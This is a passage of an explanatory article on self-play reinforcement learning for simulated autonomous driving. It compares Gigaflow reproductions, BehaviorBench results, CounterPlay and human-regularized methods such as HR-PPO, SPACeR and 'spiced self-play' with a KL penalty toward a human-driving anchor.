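- **A different map.** Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, which probably helped it on CARLA's tight turns. Yet neither group trained on the Waymo maps used in Waymax, and there the Transformer still collided in 2.20% of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43%.
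- **No reward for stopping.** This is a natural explanation for the stop-sign violations. It is hard to compare with Gigaflow, because the Gigaflow paper mentions a stop-sign penalty in one place but describes only a red-light penalty where it defines the reward.
- **Counting red lights.** If 84% of violations on the main routes were due to the mismatch, removing them would cut the Transformer's rate from 2.20 to about 0.35. Gigaflow's rate was 0.01. Gigaflow also faced CARLA's rule after training with what seems to be a very similar penalty, and Sisask and colleagues cannot explain why it broke the rule so rarely.

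The study shows that another group can follow the published recipe with public tools and still get a policy that avoids most crashes but breaks important rules. It doesn't refute Gigaflow's results, because it changed the map, the network, the reward and the amount of training all at once.

### Meeting unfamiliar drivers

Cornelisse and Vinitsky also helped test self-play against other kinds of traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the University of Freiburg and Bosch, introduced BehaviorBench, a benchmark that runs in PufferDrive. The benchmark's harder half consists of 1,000 WOMD scenes chosen for features such as crossing paths, near misses and dense traffic. The policy under test drives one car, surrounded by one of eight kinds of traffic.

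The main self-play policy trained for 100 billion steps with a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its results depended heavily on the other agents around it.

| Other cars | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy like its own | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART, an imitation model | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Human replay | 21.2% | 63.7% |

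The collision rate in replay is partly due to replayed cars being unable to react. But a rule-based planner called PDM caused collisions in only 3.1% of the same scenes, so most of those crashes were avoidable. PDM's caution meant that it reached only 21.2% of its goals. The self-play policy's collision rate also rose from 0.5% to 4.0% with IDM cars, even though they brake for the vehicle ahead. The policy seems to have learned to drive in a way that depends on other cars behaving as it would.

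Distelzweig and colleagues tested the policy at intervals up to 100 billion training steps and found that more training did not remove the problem. Its collision rate with copies of itself stayed near zero, while its rate with IDM traffic stayed about ten times higher and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

On nuPlan, the self-play policy scored 67 and PDM scored 92. Part of that difference arises because nuPlan scores comfort, which the policy's simple reward leaves out. In BehaviorBench's harder scenes with IDM traffic, the self-play policy did better, scoring 45 to PDM's 24. PDM cannot change lanes and often fails to get through these scenes. The researchers then combined the two, using PDM by default and the self-play policy whenever all of PDM's plans failed. The combination scored 57 in the harder scenes and 92.5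 on nuPlan.

Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's reward conditioning effective against the overfitting, but note that it takes a lot of compute and still leaves designers to choose the range of reward weights. Their own results suggest that varied rewards may not be enough at smaller scale. They trained a reward-conditioned policy for 100 billion steps, a tenth of Gigaflow's total. In its normal driving style, it caused collisions in 3.7% of the harder scenes with IDM traffic, compared with 4.0% for the simple policy.

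### Practising the failures

If a policy rarely fails in training, ordinary self-play spends most of its time on situations the policy can already handle. *CounterPlay*, from researchers in Freiburg and Karlsruhe and at the car software company CARIAD, concentrates training on the failures. It takes a reward-conditioned policy already trained for 100 billion steps and trains it for 1 billion more.

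When a car fails, CounterPlay uses the policy's estimates of future reward to find an earlier moment when success still looked likely. It restores the simulation to that moment and retries the task in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it originally didn't, or sooner than it originally did. The retry must then succeed again with fresh randomness. Finally, the policy learns to reproduce the successful driving in its normal style.

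This raised the average score across the eight kinds of traffic from 58.5 to 66.6 in BehaviorBench's harder scenes and from 66.8 to 75.9 in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. With the same amount of ordinary self-play, the scores reached only 58.7 and 68.2.

Most of the gain came from reducing hesitation. In the harder scenes, the original policy ran out of time in 23.1% of tests, often while waiting for a gap. CounterPlay turned 45.9% of those cases into safe arrivals, compared with 4.9% for more self-play. Retrying in the same style helped very little, which suggests that the policy needed a different approach.

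More self-play did cut at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 2.17%, slightly lower than CounterPlay's 2.57%. Switching the original policy to its aggressive style also raised its score, to 69.9, but increased at-fault collisions to 4.38%. CounterPlay's policy in the same aggressive style scored 73.6 with a collision rate of 1.92%, so its advantage is greater assertiveness without the extra crashes.

The method can find only solutions that one of its five hand-chosen styles produces, and the researchers tested it on a single starting policy. They also didn't measure what happened to the surrounding vehicles after training. Although the other cars in the retries use the self-play policy, the improvement carried over to unfamiliar traffic. In the harder scenes, the score rose from 49.0 to 59.7 with IDM cars and from 55.7 to 63.5 with human replay.

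## How does the lab try to make its agents fit in with people?

The lab's main method keeps self-play and adds a small penalty when the agent's choices differ from those a person would probably make. The agent still learns from the reward to arrive safely, and the penalty pushes it to do so the way a person would. A newer project instead aims to train agents that work out the habits of whoever they meet.

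### Human-Regularized PPO

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO) to apply this penalty to driving. Similar penalties had already helped agents coordinate with people in the board game Diplomacy.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky used behavioural cloning to train a reference policy on 200 WOMD scenes, about 30 minutes of driving. They copied only the Waymo car that recorded each scene, because its recorded movements are more accurate than those of the cars around it. They then trained a second policy through self-play in the same 200 scenes. The training objective combined PPO's usual objective with a measure of how far the second policy's action probabilities were from the reference policy's.

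They tested each policy by having it drive one randomly chosen car among replayed human drivers in 10,000 unseen scenes. The collision figures include crashes the car could not have prevented.

| Policy | Goals reached | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Plain self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| HR-PPO | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

Compared with plain self-play, HR-PPO nearly halved collisions but left the road slightly more often. It also drove far better than the reference policy it was partly trained to imitate. The figures in the paper's abstract, a 93% success rate and a 3% collision rate, are better because HR-PPO was tested on its training scenes and controlled every car.

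The benefit was largest where drivers had to coordinate. In training scenes, when a car's path crossed at least one other, cars trained with plain self-play hit replayed cars 40–65% of the time. HR-PPO's collision rate with replayed cars stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate among copies of itself. More than 70% of the recorded paths cross no others, so the difference is much smaller in the overall averages.

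Nocturne's slow speed limited the study. Training took five days for 140 million steps, or about 320 steps a second including learning, and the policies were still improving at the end. At that pace, the lab could not find out how much human driving data the method needed.

### SPACeR uses a much larger model

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the small reference policy with a large imitation model trained on Waymo's recordings. The work came mainly from UC Berkeley and Applied Intuition, a vehicle-software company. Kevin Joseph of NYU, who co-wrote several of the lab's papers, contributed while interning at the company.

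A little like a language model, the reference model assigns probabilities to 200 short movements for each road user, based on the road and everyone's earlier movements. It uses information about the whole scene, while the policy gets only information about its surroundings. The large reference model is needed only during training, so the finished policy has about 65,000 parameters and simulates scenes roughly nine times faster than the imitation models.

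SPACeR also measures the difference from human driving in the opposite direction from HR-PPO. Its penalty is greatest when the policy often does something a person would almost never do, whereas HR-PPO's is greatest when the policy almost rules out something a person would often do.

SPACeR scored 0.741 on the Waymo Sim Agents realism metric, which runs from 0 to 1. Plain self-play scored 0.710, a version of HR-PPO scored 0.716, and CAT-K, the best imitation model in the comparison, scored 0.766. These tests don't show how much of SPACeR's lead over HR-PPO came from the larger model, because the two methods also used different penalties.

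The reference model's quality mattered surprisingly little. When Chang and colleagues used a much smaller one that scored only 0.636, the resulting policy still scored 0.732. A weak reference model can evidently be enough if the policy learns to drive through self-play.

### A pinch of human data

PufferDrive let the lab return to HR-PPO and give its agents about 140 times as much practice as before. The updated method, which Cornelisse and colleagues call spiced self-play in their 2026 "pinch of human data" paper, has two stages.

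First, they train a behavioural-cloning model, called the anchor, on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving, inferring the actions from the recorded positions. They then freeze the anchor, so it learns nothing more.

Second, they train a new policy from scratch through 20 billion steps of self-play, or about 63 years of driving. This takes 15 hours on one consumer GPU. Training minimises

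L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × E[KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o))]

where

- θ stands for the policy network's adjustable weights, and L(θ) is the total loss;
- L_PPO(θ) is the usual PPO loss;
- o is what an agent observes at one moment;
- τ(·|o) is the anchor's probability for each possible action, given that observation;
- π_θ(·|o) is the policy's probability for each action;
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the anchor's;
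- E is the average over the observations that agents meet during self-play;
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used 0.075, and a value of 0 gives plain self-play.

For each observation, the divergence adds up τ(a|o) × ln(τ(a|o) / π_θ(a|o)) over every action a.

Suppose that a car at the narrow gap can only wait or go, and the anchor gives waiting a probability of 0.8. If the policy gives it 0.3, the divergence is

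0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.785 − 0.251 = 0.534

and the penalty is 0.075 × 0.534 = 0.040. Other policies would receive these penalties:

| Policy's probability of waiting | Divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| 0.30 | 0.534 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 3.186 | 0.239 |

The penalty for small departures from the anchor is almost zero, so the reward can still correct the anchor's mistakes. The penalty is much larger when the agent nearly rules out a common human choice. When two conventions earn the same reward, as A and B do at the gap, even a small penalty can steer early training towards the human one.

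E covers situations that agents reach in self-play, so the policy also gets guidance after its own mistakes, which behavioural cloning alone does not provide. That guidance may be poor because the anchor learned only from recorded situations.

### Fewer crashes, more cars off the road

In the main test, one policy-controlled car drove among replayed human road users in 10,000 unseen scenes. It succeeded in a scene if it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

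| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days (SMART, imitation only) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

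Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. More data changed that rate by less than the reported uncertainty. But off-road events more than doubled, and overall success barely changed. Ten minutes of data increased total collisions and lowered success.

SMART isn't given a destination, so its at-fault collision rate is a fairer comparison than its success rate.

The remaining collisions were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's velocity, a common indicator of injury risk. Under plain self-play, the change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of 213 collisions, or about 50. With the penalty, it exceeded 15 mph in 2.0% of 62 collisions, or about one. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second (about 33 to 17 mph).

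The paper also reports that the average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, but the first figure doesn't fit the rest of its data. The shares of plain self-play collisions that exceeded 1, 5 and 15 mph imply an average of at least 2.5 metres per second. If those shares are right, the paper understates the improvement.

**Driving pace.** Plain self-play agents finished in 38 steps (3.8 seconds) on average, while agents with the penalty took 64 (6.4 seconds). PPO discounts later rewards, which encourages agents to hurry. At the study's setting, a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. The penalty offsets some of that pressure. Compared with the recorded driver, it reduced the average error along the direction of travel from 13.3 to 5.6 metres and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In the videos, agents with the penalty also leave more room, cut in less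 and give way more often at junctions.

The Sim Agents realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human driving and did not improve with more. SMART scored 0.755 despite crashing more often, so a higher score does not necessarily mean safer driving. One of Chang and colleagues' agents received a low map score because it stayed safely on the road where the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

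### Is it really only 30 minutes?

The policy copies human *actions* from 200 nine-second recordings, which total 30 minutes, 2,500 times less than SMART's 52 days. But self-play also uses maps, starting positions and speeds, and destinations from up to 50,000 WOMD scenes, which total 125 hours of recording.

This extra information includes traces of human behaviour. Each destination is the last recorded position of a real road user, so it usually lies in a lane that person chose. An agent that starts and ends on the correct side of the road gets a strong hint about where to drive in between.

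The number of scenes matters a great deal. In an appendix, Cornelisse and colleagues kept the 30-minute anchor and varied the scenes used for self-play. With only 10 scenes, the policy caused collisions in 14% of human-replay tests, compared with 0.7% when it trained on 50,000. They also tested the policies in the 200 held-out scenes where the Waymo car's path crossed the most others. The at-fault collision rates there were:

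| Scenes used in self-play | No human driving | 30-minute anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

The rates are higher than in the main results because these scenes are harder. Another figure in the appendix gives plain self-play an at-fault rate of 0.5–1% with 50,000 scenes, but the main table gives 2.1%. The lower rate is probably the one among copies of the policy, because it fits both the self-play results in the main table and the gap of 1.5 percentage points that the appendix reports between the two tests.

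Plain self-play used the same maps, starting positions and destinations, so the comparison is fair, and the human actions clearly helped. The comparison with imitation learning needs more care because "2,500 times less" refers only to driving demonstrations, and the complete method still depends on thousands of recorded scenes. The researchers argue that these scenes are much cheaper to collect than driving demonstrations. Gigaflow's synthetic maps suggest that recordings may not be essential, but the study didn't test the anchor without them.

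The 30 minutes also come from a narrow group, the expert drivers who drive Waymo's cars. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that the method might seem to need little data only because Waymo's recordings are so similar to one another. A city with more varied driving might require more data.

### How far the evidence goes

In the hard scenes, policies trained with at least 30 minutes of human driving and 50,000 scenes caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time. The 30-minute policy's rate was 2.6%, compared with 2.7% for SMART, so it lost most of the advantage it had in ordinary scenes.

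With IDM traffic, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. At-fault collisions fell from 3.8% under plain self-play to 2.8% with 30 minutes of data, but were 3.6% with three hours. Overall success was about 89% in all three cases.

An agent can do very well in the human replay test by learning to drive around cars that never react. Agents trained directly against replayed cars caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of replay tests, better than any policy in the main table. Among copies of themselves, however, they collided 0.8–1.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% for policies trained with 30 minutes of human data. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test their agents with live drivers or on real roads, and they say performance there remains an open question.

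PufferDrive 2.0 also has no traffic lights, so the study doesn't show whether an anchor would prevent the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues found.

*TerraZero* criticises HR-PPO for tying agents to recorded driving instead of letting self-play explore freely. The penalty does limit exploration, but agents can still perform much better than their anchor. The 30-minute anchor alone succeeded in only 37% of human-replay tests, compared with 97% for the policy trained with it. The rise in off-road events may mean that some of the anchor's faults carry over. Cornelisse and colleagues do not know exactly how self-play corrects the other faults, and suggest trying a stronger anchor.

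*CounterPlay*, a paper from outside the lab, compared its own method with an adaptation of spiced self-play that added the human-anchoring penalty only in the final 1 billion steps. In the harder BehaviorBench scenes, the adaptation did no better on average than more ordinary self-play. In randomly chosen scenes, it scored about 2 points higher on average but about 3 points lower against human replay. These results are weak evidence against the lab's version, which applies the penalty from the start, before the agents have settled on their own conventions.

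Emerge Lab has released the code for spiced self-play, so other groups can test the original method.

### Adapting to each driver

An anchor gives the agent a single model of human behaviour, learned before it meets anyone. This causes problems when people follow different conventions. Suppose half the recorded drivers at the gap follow convention A and half follow B. Before the other car shows what it will do, the anchor gives waiting a probability of about 0.5, so the penalty pushes the policy towards waiting at random about half the time.

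The DeepMind-funded project with Edward Hughes, *Adapting to Partners Quickly and Safely in Unforeseen Situations*, aims to solve this with meta-learning. According to NYU Tandon, the researchers plan to train agents with many synthetic partners that drive in different styles. An agent should start as safely as possible, then adapt as it learns about the people around it.

At the gap, an agent on the clear side might slow down first and watch the car on the van's side. Drivers who follow A might brake early 90% of the time, and those who follow B 10% of the time. If the agent starts out considering A and B equally likely, seeing the other car brake early raises the probability of A from 50% to 90%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 99%, and the agent can go. Practice with many partners could teach a meta-learned policy to respond in a similar way, though it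 wouldn't necessarily calculate these probabilities.

Spiced self-play gives an agent less reason to learn this. The agent's network has a memory, but every partner in training uses the same policy, so there are no differences in driving style to discover.

The new approach depends on the synthetic partners being varied enough. If none of them resembles the drivers in a particular city, the agent may misinterpret those drivers' behavior. NYU Tandon notes that agents could make unsafe decisions if they infer people's intentions wrongly, and describes plans for safety checks and simulations that include real people.

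*Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), a paper from another group, describes a simulated car that learns to merge among vehicles with different driving styles. After about ten rounds of updates, its policy matched one trained for the specific test task, and it adapted faster than a policy trained for a different task. Ideally, the NYU project's agent would adjust while driving, as it learns about its surroundings.

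The NYU project does not appear to have produced a paper yet. The lab has a public code repository called *Adaptive Driving Agent*, but its description is still PufferDrive's standard one, and it has no releases or reported results.
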